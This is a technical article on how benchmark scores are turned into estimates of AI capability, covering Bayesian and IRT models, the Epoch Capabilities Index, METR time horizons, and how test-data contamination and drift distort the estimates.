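# Estimating AI Capability from Benchmarks When the Test Data Are Contaminated or Change over Time

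## What a benchmark score is evidence of

A benchmark is a standard test for AI systems, made up of a set of tasks, a rule for scoring the answers and, usually, a public table that ranks systems by score. Developers use benchmarks to compare systems and follow progress. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the scores also influence decisions about procurement, investment and governance.

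*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces the benchmark format to the late 1980s, when the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency wanted to know whether the research it funded was making progress. The agency adopted a scheme in which researchers built their systems on public data and were then tested on data they had not seen, so a high score could not come from memorised answers.

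Withholding the test is much harder with large language models, because developers train them on text from much of the internet. Talwar (2026) observes in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability* that a developer may leave a test out of the training data but still include the sources used to compile it. Even a hidden test can leak over time. Benchmarks also change as their maintainers correct faulty questions, rebuild the test software and replace graders.

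Evaluators estimate what a system can do from its scores, using statistical models that are often Bayesian or equivalent to a Bayesian calculation. Such a model assumes that one of its hypotheses describes how the scores arise. When leaks and revisions to the test data make this assumption false, it is unclear what the estimates mean and whether an evaluator who knows it is false still has good reason to update on the scores. Capability is hard to measure even without leaks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), performance depends so heavily on the test examples and the prompt that it is hard to prove with high confidence that a system cannot perform certain dangerous tasks.

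### The target of the estimate

Capability here means the success rate a system would have, under stated conditions, on a stated population of tasks that its training did not include. Other definitions are possible. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, argue that anyone who treats a score as evidence of capability has already adopted some theory of what being capable means, usually without stating it. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats a capability as a construct, a theoretical quantity that nobody can measure directly. A success rate is a simpler definition. Nobody can observe it directly either, because the population of tasks is larger than any test, but it is clear what would make an estimate of it correct.

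An item is one question or task in a benchmark, and a trial is one attempt at an item. The harness is the software, prompts and tools used to test a system. It belongs among the "stated conditions" because a system's score with a poorly suited prompt reveals little about what it could do with a better one. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, makes this point.

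In statistics, an estimand is the exact quantity that an estimate aims at. Binette and Reiter (2024), in *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, borrow the idea from guidelines for clinical trials and break an estimand into four parts: a metric, a population, a way of acquiring the data (including how to handle missing or inconsistent answers) and a way of summarising the results. The share of undergraduate chemistry exam questions that a system answers correctly at the first attempt, with refusals counted as errors, is close to an estimand, whereas "accuracy in chemistry" is too vague to be one. The choice of population can decide which system looks better. In an example from Binette and Reiter, the mix of questions, along dimensions that nobody measured, causes two language models to be ranked in the wrong order. Both the systems and the benchmark are fixed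 in that example, so the error is not due to chance and rerunning the test would not correct it.

### Two accuracies and their error bars

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues) as NIST AI 800-3. The report distinguishes two quantities that a benchmark score can estimate, though reporting a single percentage tends to obscure the difference. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the benchmark's fixed set of questions. Generalized accuracy is performance on all potential questions similar to those.

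The same percentage can serve as an estimate of either, but the error bars differ. Write pᵢ for the chance that the system solves item i on a single trial. Benchmark accuracy is the average of pᵢ over the n items in the test, and the observed score can miss it for only one reason: the system is inconsistent and may solve an item on one trial and fail it on the next. Generalized accuracy is the average over the whole population of items. Now there is a second source of error, since another draw of n items might have been easier or harder. With m trials per item, the variance of the observed score around each target is

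benchmark accuracy: W / (n × m)

generalized accuracy: W / (n × m) + B / n

where W is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), the inconsistency within items, and B is the variance of pᵢ between items.

Suppose a system takes a 200-item test, always solving half of the items and solving each of the others one time in five. Its expected score is 0.60, with within-item variance W = 0.08 and between-item variance B = 0.16. After one trial per item, the 95% margin is about ±0.04 for benchmark accuracy and ±0.07 for generalized accuracy. After ten trials per item, the margin for benchmark accuracy shrinks to ±0.01, while the margin for generalized accuracy is still close to ±0.06. More trials can bring the margin for benchmark accuracy arbitrarily close to zero, but only more items can greatly reduce the margin for generalized accuracy.

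The split between W and B varies in real data. *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, describes two tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark on which a set of language models averaged roughly 83%. On word problems about small tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question but varied a lot from question to question. On a task about spotting invalid logical arguments, the reverse was true. According to the summary, two systems may also differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A benchmark result may therefore support the claim that one system beats another on the test's questions, but not on similar questions.

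Anyone interested in capability wants to know how well a model would perform on tasks similar to those in the benchmark. Error bars can't show whether the tasks that the evaluator cares about are similar in this sense.

### Bayes' rule on a clean test

Bayes' rule is a recipe for getting from the observed answers to the estimand. The evaluator starts with a set of hypotheses about how the answers arise, called the model class, and spreads probability over them before looking at the data. That spread is the prior. Each hypothesis gives the observed data some probability, its likelihood. The rule multiplies prior by likelihood for each hypothesis and rescales the results so that they add up to one. What comes out is the posterior:

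posterior(θ) = prior(θ) × likelihood(θ) / (the same product, summed over every θ in the class)

Suppose that a system attempts 200 items once each and solves 120. Under every hypothesis in the model class, the system solves each item independently with the same probability θ. The hypotheses differ only in the value of θ, which is between 0 and 1. The likelihood of the observed answers is θ¹²⁰(1 − θ)⁸⁰, which is about 56 times as large at θ = 0.6 as at θ = 0.5, and about 90 times as large as at θ = 0.7. With a uniform prior over θ, most of the posterior probability is therefore close to 0.6.

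*Position: Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) gives the exact posterior for this setting. It is a Beta distribution, a standard distribution over values from 0 to 1, whose parameters are one plus the number of successes and one plus the number of failures. Here that is Beta(121, 81), which has a mean of 121/202, or 0.599. Given the model class and the prior, there is a 95% probability that θ lies in the central interval from about 0.53 to 0.67.

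Very little of this depends on using Bayesian methods. The uniform prior has the same effect on the estimate as adding two items, one solved and one failed, and *Don't Pass@k* (2025) proves that ranking systems by the Bayesian estimate with a uniform prior gives the same order as ranking them by average accuracy. For this 200-item test, the textbook error bar, which uses a normal approximation, also runs from 0.53 to 0.67. Reporting a percentage with a standard error therefore involves nearly the same calculation and relies on the same assumptions. More elaborate models, such as those that give each item its own difficulty or relate success to the length of a task, rely on them too. The two methods give different intervals on small tests. If a system solves 20 items out of 20, the textbook interval shrinks to the single point 1.0, while the Bayesian interval starts at about 0.84.

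The denominator sums over only the hypotheses in the class, so their posterior probabilities add up to one even if none of them is true. If the evaluator left out the hypothesis that the system had seen some of the questions, no set of answers can make that hypothesis probable.

### From the test to new tasks

Strictly, the interval from 0.53 to 0.67 is for the θ of the model class, and applying it to new tasks requires further assumptions. Freiesleben and Zezulka list three that together suffice for inferring performance on unseen data from the same source: the test data are independent of the system, the items are drawn independently from one distribution, and there are enough items. Comparing scores over time also requires the test and its scoring to stay the same.

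The assumption about draws often fails. Many benchmarks include several questions about the same passage, and Bowyer and colleagues point out that some passages are easier for a system than others, so ten questions on one passage provide less information than ten questions on ten passages. Jo and Wilson add that each question usually appears in only one hand-written phrasing, and language models are sensitive to phrasing, so even a fair sample of questions may poorly represent the ways people ask them.

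A test can be more or less independent of the system it evaluates. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that some dependence, such as when developers adjust a system after seeing earlier scores, does not always invalidate the inference from a score, though it can widen the error bounds considerably. Exposure to the test itself during training is a more serious problem. Talwar proves that an evaluator who sees only a system's outputs on a test that may have been part of its training can evaluate it accurately only if the target distribution is close to having small support, meaning that a modest number of distinct inputs makes up nearly all of the distribution. In his example of the benign case, customers repeatedly ask a transit agency's chatbot the price of a monthly pass, and the agency wants the right answer even if the question occurs throughout the training data. Prior exposure is not a flaw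 when estimating how well the chatbot answers such questions, but it is when estimating capability, which here means success on tasks the system has not met.

Jo and Wilson model a system's observed score on an item as the sum of its true score, random error, and separate shifts caused by phrasing, by settings such as sampling temperature, and by context such as the system prompt. Random errors average out over many items, but a shift that affects every item in the same direction does not. If the settings change between two test dates, the difference in scores therefore includes any resulting shift as well as any change in the system.

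Two of these failures are contamination and drift. Contamination occurs when a system is exposed to test items or their answers, in training or during the test, which raises its score above its performance on fresh items. Drift is a change over time in the tasks, the test software, the scoring or the way items behave, so that the same score no longer means the same thing.

### A parameter that changes its meaning, and a class that does not fit

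Contamination and drift can spoil an estimate in two ways, and it is easy to confuse them.

The data can fit the model class even when the parameter θ no longer measures capability. Suppose that a system solves half of all fresh items of a certain kind. A random 40 of the benchmark's 200 items leaked into its training data, and it now always gets those right. It will solve about 80 of the other 160, for a total of about 120. A score of 120 gives the same posterior as on the clean test, Beta(121, 81). This posterior assigns a probability of about 0.2% to θ being 0.5 or lower, although the system's capability is 0.5.

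Yet θ = 0.6 correctly describes how often the system solves items from a pool of which one fifth has leaked. Song and colleagues express the gap as the score under the benchmark's own distribution minus the score under an ideal distribution that is as free of contamination as possible. Here the gap is 0.10. A larger test from the same pool would make things worse. With 20,000 items, the interval would narrow to roughly 0.593 to 0.607, and the evaluator would be more confident in the wrong quantity.

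The other failure is misspecification, which occurs when no hypothesis in the model class matches the process that produced the data. For example, suppose an evaluator gives the same system two batches of 200 comparable items, but a stricter grader marks the second. The system scores 140 on the first batch and 100 on the second. A model class that allows only one constant θ cannot explain both scores well. The best fit is θ = 0.6, and at that value a gap at least this wide would occur in fewer than one in ten thousand such pairs.

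The evaluator can notice this only by keeping the batches separate. The pooled total is 240 out of 400, which is again a rate of 0.6, and no other rate fits that total better. Any total can be fitted this well, because the class contains every rate from 0 to 1. A pooled pass rate can therefore stop measuring capability without any sign of misfit.

Misfit does not show that the parameter's meaning has changed. Suppose the system that always solves half of the items and solves the rest one time in five now gets ten trials per item. A constant θ of 0.6 predicts that the system will solve about one item in 165 on all ten trials. It actually solves half of them on all ten, so the hypothesis of a constant θ is false. The pooled rate is still about 0.60, which is the correct generalized accuracy. But treating the 2,000 answers as independent makes the margin of error too small, at ±0.02 instead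 of almost ±0.06.

If we have only a pooled rate from one exposed benchmark, we need other evidence that the parameter it estimates still represents capability, such as results on fresh items, training records or other tests of the same ability. This is a question of construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines as whether a test measures the phenomenon it is intended to measure. One classical check is to compare scores across benchmarks. In an example from *Quantifying construct validity*, scores on the mathematics benchmarks MATH and FrontierMath should track each other more closely than MATH scores track scores on geography trivia. If they don't, it is hard to justify calling either benchmark a measure of mathematical skill. This check would not detect a leak that raised both mathematics scores together.

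## The statistical models that turn scores into capability estimates

One success rate θ per system is enough to compare systems that took the same test. Published capability estimates usually cover systems that took different tests, sometimes years apart, so evaluators need statistical models that also account for how hard each test was. Most of these models use the logistic function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. It gives 0.5 at x = 0, 0.73 at x = 1 and 0.88 at x = 2.

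### Item response theory

Item response theory (IRT) comes from educational testing, where students may sit different versions of an exam. In its simplest form, it gives each system an ability θ, which can now be any number, and each item a difficulty b:

chance of success = σ(θ − b)

A system with ability 1 solves an item of difficulty 0 about 73% of the time and an item of difficulty 2 about 27% of the time. These predictions depend only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding the same amount to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change them. The evaluator therefore has to fix the zero point by convention.

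This one-parameter form gives every item the same power to separate strong systems from weak ones. The two-parameter form, which *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) adopts for AI systems, adds a discrimination a for each item. A third parameter, c, allows for lucky guesses:

chance of success = c + (1 − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

On a multiple-choice question with four options, c is about 0.25. With a = 1, the system of ability 1 then gets an item of difficulty 2 right about 45% of the time.

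Discrimination changes what the ability estimate measures. If all systems take the same items, the one-parameter estimate depends only on how many they solve. In the two-parameter form, each solved item counts in proportion to its discrimination. Suppose a test has ten items of difficulty 0, five with discrimination 2 and five with discrimination 0.5, and two systems solve six items each. The most likely ability is about 1.1 for a system that solves all five high-discrimination items and one other, but about −0.3 for a system that solves one high-discrimination item and all five others. Jo and Wilson conclude that IRT introduces a different theory of capability, in which ability is a parameter of the formula rather than accuracy itself. To get a success rate from θ, an evaluator has to average the predicted chance of success over a stated population of items.

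Evaluators accept this complication because item-level models extract more information from the answers. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) used IRT in *Lost in Benchmarks?* because leaderboards disagreed with one another and separated the top systems poorly. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* applies IRT to 192 language models' answers to more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks, and reports predicting performance from 1–3% of the questions.

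The formulas assume that a single ability governs every item and that a more able system is more likely to solve each one. They also assume that a system's answers are independent of one another, given its ability and the item parameters, and that each item is equally hard for all systems. A leaked item violates the last assumption because it becomes easier only for the systems that saw it.

Some of the one-parameter model's assumptions can be checked. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) ranks systems by overall success rate and items by how often systems solve them, then measures how far the responses depart from the order the model implies. It accepts an inversion rate of up to 0.3, so even data that pass may depart from the model quite a lot. The paper then fits the model by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which draws random samples from a posterior too complicated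 to write down.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, applies the two-parameter idea to whole benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, introduced the method behind its Epoch Capabilities Index:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a system with C = D should score 50%. The slope α reflects how widely the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. If they vary a lot, scores rise slowly as C increases.

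The dataset held 1,324 scores from 179 systems on 38 benchmarks, which is fewer than one in five of the possible system-benchmark pairs. Two systems that were never tested on the same benchmark can be compared only through other systems whose scores link their benchmarks. For this reason, Ho and colleagues left out systems with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. Some scores came from Epoch's own tests, which used a consistent setup, and the rest came from outside sources, which generally did not use the same harness for every system.

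Ho and colleagues fitted the formula by least squares, choosing the parameters that minimise the sum of the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores plus a small L2 penalty, a multiple of the sum of the squared parameters. The data alone cannot fix the scale, because doubling every slope while halving every capability and difficulty leaves all predictions unchanged, as does shifting all capabilities and difficulties by the same amount. They therefore set the slope of the WinoGrande benchmark to 1 and its difficulty to 0.

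Epoch AI has since moved to a fully Bayesian version, described in its *Methodology*, that keeps the formula but samples capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by MCMC. Each score follows a beta distribution around its predicted value, with a standard deviation of 2s√(μ(1 − μ)), where μ is the predicted score and s is a noise level estimated for each benchmark. Least squares gives a five-point error the same weight everywhere on the scale, whereas in the new version the expected noise at a predicted score of 98% is 28% of the noise at 50%, which makes sense because scores cannot exceed 100%.

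Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150 in every draw from the posterior. These two values therefore have no uncertainty, and the interval for any other system describes only the uncertainty in its position relative to these two. In Epoch's table of frontier systems, for example, OpenAI's o1 has an index of 142.7, with a 90% interval from 140.9 to 143.7.

An index value does not correspond to a fixed level of task performance. Epoch expects a system at 145 to score 49% on WeirdML, a benchmark with a shallow slope, and a system at 150 to score 59%. On ARC-AGI, which is equally difficult but has a steeper slope, the same five-point increase raises the expected score from 48% to 72%.

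### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own, measures difficulty in a unit that people can interpret: the time a skilled human needs. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula:

chance of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task and β is a slope. When t equals h, the predicted chance of success is 50%, so h is the system's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon on the same curve is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is shorter than h and approaches h as β increases.

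The formula resembles the two-parameter form of IRT, with log h as ability and log t as difficulty. However, METR takes the difficulty of a task from human times instead of estimating it from the systems' answers, and it fits a slope for each system instead of each item. METR can therefore fit each system separately, and adding a new system does not change the estimates for the others.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced the current suite, which has about 230 tasks from about 80 families of similar tasks. Each task gets a weight of one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks. METR calculates error bars with a hierarchical bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples task families, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks, and refits the curve each time to measure how much the horizon varies. The intervals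 are wide. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty for a given system, although the formula treats them as equally hard. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeds on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, and always fails on another third. If each attempt at such a task had an independent 50% chance of success, a system would succeed six times out of six on only one task in 64. The bootstrap partly corrects for this by resampling whole tasks and families instead of treating attempts as independent evidence.

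### Hierarchical Bayesian models

Evaluation data are often nested: attempts within items, items within benchmarks, benchmarks within broader domains. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, present a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, for modelling all these levels at once. In outline, its simplest example is

correct answers in domain j ~ Binomial(nⱼ, pⱼ)

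log-odds of pⱼ ~ Normal(m, v)

The sign ~ means "follows the distribution", nⱼ is the number of answers, and the log-odds of p is log(p / (1 − p)), the inverse of the logistic function. The overall level m and the spread v between domains also have priors. The model uses partial pooling, so each domain's estimate also draws on data from the other domains. The estimate for a domain with few answers moves towards m, while the estimate for a domain with thousands of answers stays close to its raw success rate. Partial pooling assumes that the domains resemble draws from one common population.

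Luettgau and colleagues applied the hierarchical model to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using 1,257 answers on coding items and 6,768 on reasoning items. It estimated performance at 0.47 for coding and 0.84 for reasoning, and put overall performance midway between the two. A plain average over all answers is higher, at about 0.78, because most of the items are reasoning items. The two overall figures estimate different quantities, since the plain average weights every item equally and the hierarchical model weights every domain equally. The paper treats the plain average as an overestimate, but it is about right for a user who asks five reasoning questions for every coding question.

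The choice of prior matters more in small samples. In this example, the prior on the spread is so tight that it implies two domains would seldom differ by more than about 0.3 in log-odds, while the real difference is about 1.8. The thousands of answers here are enough to override the prior, but Luettgau and colleagues recommend the framework especially for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, where a prior this tight could hide a real difference between domains.

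HiBayES includes checks on the sampling, such as whether independent runs agree and whether the sampler reports few or no numerical failures. Epoch applies similar standards to every fit. Passing these checks means that the computer has found the posterior for the chosen model class, but every hypothesis in that class could still be false. HiBayES also compares candidate models by their estimated accuracy on new data, though even the best candidate may be poor. Comparing the real data with data simulated from the fitted model would be a more direct test, but Luettgau and colleagues mention it without working through it.

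### Penalties that act as priors

HiBayES and the current Epoch index are described as Bayesian. The 2025 version of the index and METR's time horizon use optimisation to find the single set of parameters that best satisfies some criterion. The result is often the mode, or peak, of a posterior, even though nobody wrote down a prior.

Least squares with an L2 penalty is the standard case. Suppose that each score equals its predicted value plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation s, and that each parameter has a Gaussian prior centred on zero with standard deviation r. Taking the negative logarithm of prior times likelihood gives, apart from a constant,

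(sum of squared errors) / (2s²) + (sum of squared parameters) / (2r²)

The posterior is highest where this expression is lowest. Multiplying the expression by 2s² leaves the minimum in the same place and gives the sum of squared errors plus s²/r² times the sum of squared parameters. This is penalised least squares with a penalty weight of s²/r², so a heavier penalty corresponds to a narrower prior.

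Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* calls the old method "frequentist" and gives the penalty weight as 0.1 divided by the number of free parameters. With 179 systems and 38 benchmarks, the weight is about 0.0004. If scores are typically off by ten percentage points, the implied prior has a standard deviation of about 5. The estimated capabilities in the 2025 paper's table of notable systems range from 1.40 for Claude 2.0 to 2.65 for GPT-5, so this prior had little influence on systems with many scores.

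METR's penalty had more effect. Until March 2026, the method maximised ten times the weighted log-likelihood minus β², which is equivalent to putting a Gaussian prior centred on zero on the slope β. A slope of zero would mean that task length makes no difference to success, which is an implausible central guess. METR describes the penalty as a mistake. It made all the curves slightly too shallow, which tended to lower the 50% horizons of weak systems and raise those of strong ones. Removing its influence cut the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20% on the same data.

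The corrected method maximizes the weighted likelihood, which is equivalent to finding the posterior mode under a flat prior. METR's intervals still differ in meaning from Bayesian ones, because they describe how far the estimate would move if the suite had contained other tasks. But each of these methods can fit only the curves its formula allows, so its estimates depend on whether one of those curves is close to the truth.

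### Misfit without contamination or drift

METR tested this on the results of Claude Opus 4.6, its top-scoring system at the time. It changed the data so that the system passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, then refitted the curve. The altered results are strictly better than the real ones, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours.

The logistic model assumes that the log-odds of success change linearly with the logarithm of task length, so one slope applies to both very short and very long tasks. A steep slope implies near-certain success on short tasks, but language models sometimes fail them. Each such failure lowers the log-likelihood by 6.9 if the predicted success rate was 99.9%, but by only 2.3 if it was 90%. A few failures on trivial tasks are therefore enough to flatten the whole fitted curve.

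METR's figures imply a slope of about 0.6 for the real data and about 0.9 for the altered data. On a one-minute task, the shallow curve predicts failure about 2% of the time and the steep curve about 0.3%. The curves cross at a little over five hours, where both predict success about 62% of the time. The steep curve then falls to 50% at 9 hours and the shallow curve at 12. The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so there is little data on long tasks to correct the shallow curve. Of the systems METR checked, only Opus 4.6, whose horizon was closest to the suite's upper limit, lost much of its 50% horizon when METR altered the short tasks.

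Both fits use the same suite and test software, and the AI models' training data did not change between them. The problem is that no curve in the statistical model class combines occasional slips on easy tasks with a steep decline on hard ones. More data of the same kind would not fix this, because the estimate would converge to the pseudo-true value, which is the best fit available within the class.

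METR tried about ten other ways of relating success to task length. One variant capped the chance of success at 99.5%, to allow for slips. Others used curves with thicker tails, or minimised squared errors, which are less sensitive to confident mistakes. A few, such as a rolling average, assumed no formula. For Opus 4.6, estimates from the reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and about 2 for the 80% horizon. Across recent systems, alternative fits lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

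To compare the methods, METR left out one task family at a time, fitted each curve to the remaining results and predicted the system's success on the missing family. A logistic curve with one common slope for all systems made the best predictions by both squared error and likelihood. METR interprets this as a sign that the noise from estimating a separate slope for each system outweighs the benefit. Because the common slope gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of only a little over 8 hours, its better predictions are evidence against the 12-hour figure. This evidence is not conclusive, because the comparison averages over the whole suite, which has few tasks near the disputed length.

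The formula also fits poorly because it treats task lengths as exact. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length. For tasks that have only a researcher's estimate, the factor is 4. The longest recorded times are probably overestimates, as the largest values in noisy data usually are, and this inflates the horizons of the strongest systems. METR tried to correct for this by adding extra noise to the task lengths, measuring how the horizon changed and extrapolating back to zero noise. The table shows the results for Opus 4.6. Its uncorrected figures, except the first, are calculated from the percentage changes that METR reports.

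| Curve | 50% horizon | After correction for noisy task lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, separate slope | 12 h | 7 h 38 min |
| Logistic, success capped at 99.5% | about 11 h | 7 h 4 min |
| Logistic, common slope | about 8 h 20 min | 7 h 51 min |
| Weibull survival curve | about 11 h | 6 h 49 min |

The corrected figures agree much more closely, which suggests that the noise caused some of the disagreement between curves. The figures are still rough. When METR added about as much noise as the data already contain, the horizon stayed the same in some simulations and more than doubled in others.

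METR points out that reasonable alternatives generally stay inside its published intervals, and that the choice of tasks is the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in each direction. This is a fair defence of the current numbers, but it would weaken if the suite grew, because more tasks would narrow the intervals without improving the shape of the curve. An earlier METR note recommends a more flexible curve to anyone with a large enough benchmark. METR had not used one itself, partly because it had too few tasks to fit more parameters.

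### One number for many skills

The Epoch index has a different weakness. Its formula assumes that each system has a single capability level across all benchmarks, which Ho and colleagues say is false. They used this assumption to find out whether the simplest version of the model would be informative.

The residuals, the gaps between actual and predicted scores, show where the statistical model fails. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images as well as text, Gemini systems did better than predicted and several Claude systems did worse. No single capability value can fit both benchmarks, because raising a Claude system's value to match its coding score would also raise its predicted GeoBench score, which is already too high. Ho and colleagues take the pattern as weak evidence that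 developers optimise for different skills.

The fitted capability is therefore a kind of average over skills, weighted according to which benchmarks Epoch includes. A collection with more coding benchmarks would raise Claude systems relative to Gemini systems even if neither changed. The narrow interval for o1 does not include this source of uncertainty, because it is calculated assuming a single scale. Epoch now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* gives each system four abilities, partly because some benchmarks are trivial for humans and hard for AI systems, which a single scale of difficulty cannot express.

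Still, the 2025 model, which gives each AI system a single capability number, explained 81% of the variance on average on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. Estimated capability also predicted the logarithm of METR's time horizon with an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the individual benchmarks that had enough data. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* warns against reading too much into such agreement. Benchmark makers choose tasks in response to what existing systems can do, so the capability estimates and the time horizon may share the same distortions. METR similarly acknowledges that benchmark developers mostly build tasks that systems cannot do yet but may manage within a year or two.

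### Too few systems for too many items

Even a suitable formula can give poor estimates when there is too little data. Human exams usually have many test-takers and relatively few questions, while benchmarks usually have many questions and relatively few models to test. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, studied how this affects IRT estimates. They took item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used language-model benchmarks, simulated answers under three common IRT models and compared four estimation methods across 18,000 conditions.

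The two classical methods were marginal maximum likelihood, which estimates the item parameters while averaging over an assumed distribution of abilities, and MCMC, which samples from the full posterior. The other two methods, variational inference, which approximates the posterior with a simpler distribution, and a neural network, were faster. Classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks, but the methods that scaled could give unreliable rankings and item parameters when there were few systems or when abilities were not normally distributed.

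Both conditions are common in AI evaluation, where a leaderboard may list a few dozen systems, many of them clustered near the top. The study also tested the method under easier conditions than real benchmarks provide, because its simulated answers came from IRT models and real answers may not follow any IRT model. The results apply less directly to the Epoch index, which has 179 systems and treats each of its 38 benchmarks as a single item. They apply most to judgments about individual questions, such as using an item's estimated discrimination to decide whether it is faulty.

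## Contamination: when a system has seen the test

Contamination is a separate problem from poor fit, which can affect the statistical models above even when every item is new to every system. How much contamination distorts a capability estimate depends on what the system saw, because some kinds of exposure help only with the exposed items, while others also help with new ones.

### Kinds of exposure

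In verbatim leakage, the training data contain exact copies of test items, usually with their answers. The system can then repeat an answer without being able to work it out. The resulting gain in score does not carry over to new items, which have different answers, so it does not count as capability.

Paraphrased leakage is harder to prevent. Developers often delete training documents that share long runs of words with a benchmark, but Song and colleagues point out that exact matching misses reworded questions, fragments of solutions, online discussions and synthetic variants of the items. A system trained on this material still learns the answer to one particular question, so the resulting gain in its score does not count as capability either.

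A system with web access can also look up published answers during the test, even if its training ended before the test was written. This works only when someone has posted the solution, so the gain disappears on new items and doesn't reflect capability. But if the stated conditions include a browser, skill at ordinary web research is part of what the test measures. Evaluators can check for looked-up answers by logging the pages a system opens. Contamination from training is harder to check because developers seldom publish their training data.

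The disputed case is training on the type of task. A developer collects or generates thousands of problems like the benchmark's but uses none of the benchmark's own. This training can improve performance on new problems of that type.

Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026), in *When Benchmarks Leak*, measured how far such gains carry over. They fine-tuned Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models on general instructions mixed with items from one of two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU (academic and professional subjects) or TruthfulQA (resistance to common misconceptions). Each leaked item appeared three times in the training data. They gave a control copy of each model the same amount of training without any benchmark items, then tested both copies on the leaked items, on paraphrases of them, and on other items from the same benchmark that neither copy had seen. The table gives the control copy's accuracy,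 followed by the contaminated copy's.

| Benchmark | System | Leaked items | Paraphrases | Unseen items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Mistral | 0.45 → 0.89 | 0.43 → 0.88 | 0.41 → 0.48 |
| MMLU | Qwen2.5 | 0.67 → 0.91 | 0.67 → 0.87 | 0.67 → 0.74 |
| MMLU | Llama 3 | 0.58 → 0.92 | 0.57 → 0.90 | 0.55 → 0.67 |
| TruthfulQA | Mistral | 0.29 → 0.98 | 0.25 → 0.97 | 0.27 → 0.86 |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen2.5 | 0.56 → 0.98 | 0.53 → 0.95 | 0.57 → 0.89 |
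| TruthfulQA | Llama 3 | 0.47 → 0.99 | 0.47 → 0.98 | 0.45 → 0.93 |

Rewording the questions removed almost none of the gain. On MMLU, the gain on unseen items was between 16% and 35% of the gain on leaked ones, but on TruthfulQA it was between 74% and 93%. A likely reason is that the tempting answer to a TruthfulQA question is usually a popular misconception, so a system that learns to avoid tempting answers improves on the whole benchmark. Learning one MMLU fact seldom helps with another. The sizes of these effects may not transfer to commercial systems, because three repetitions during fine-tuning are much more concentrated exposure than a few copies in a huge training corpus.

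On one view, the gain on unseen items counts as capability, because the system does solve problems it has never met, and people also learn by practising a type of problem. A school that wants help with arithmetic homework has no reason to care that the system practised on similar homework. The opposing view is that the system has learned to take the test. Chai and colleagues classify training on items from the same distribution as a form of contamination, and Song and colleagues distinguish "exam-oriented competence" from the ability to transfer to tasks that are really new. Practice also makes comparisons unfair, since a system that has practised can outrank one that would do just as well after the same practice.

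Much of this disagreement is about which population of tasks the score should represent. If the population is questions written like TruthfulQA's, 0.86 is a fair estimate of the contaminated Mistral model's capability. If it is truthfulness in ordinary conversation, the experiment gives no reason to believe that the model improved from 0.27 to 0.86. Gains from training on the task type therefore count as capability on tasks like the benchmark's, but they make the score weaker evidence of the broader skill that the benchmark is supposed to measure. Readers usually care about the broader skill, so the second view is right about how people use most published scores.

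### The score as a mixture

Suppose that a share c of a benchmark's items has leaked. The system solves unseen items with probability p and leaked items with probability m. An item picked at random is unseen with probability 1 − c and leaked with probability c, so

observed accuracy = (1 − c)p + cm

Suppose a system has a true accuracy of p = 0.60, a fraction c = 0.30 of the test items has leaked, and the system's accuracy on those items is m = 0.95. The unseen items contribute 0.42 to its score and the leaked items 0.285, for a total of 0.705. A more capable system with a true accuracy of 0.65 and no exposure to the test would rank below it.

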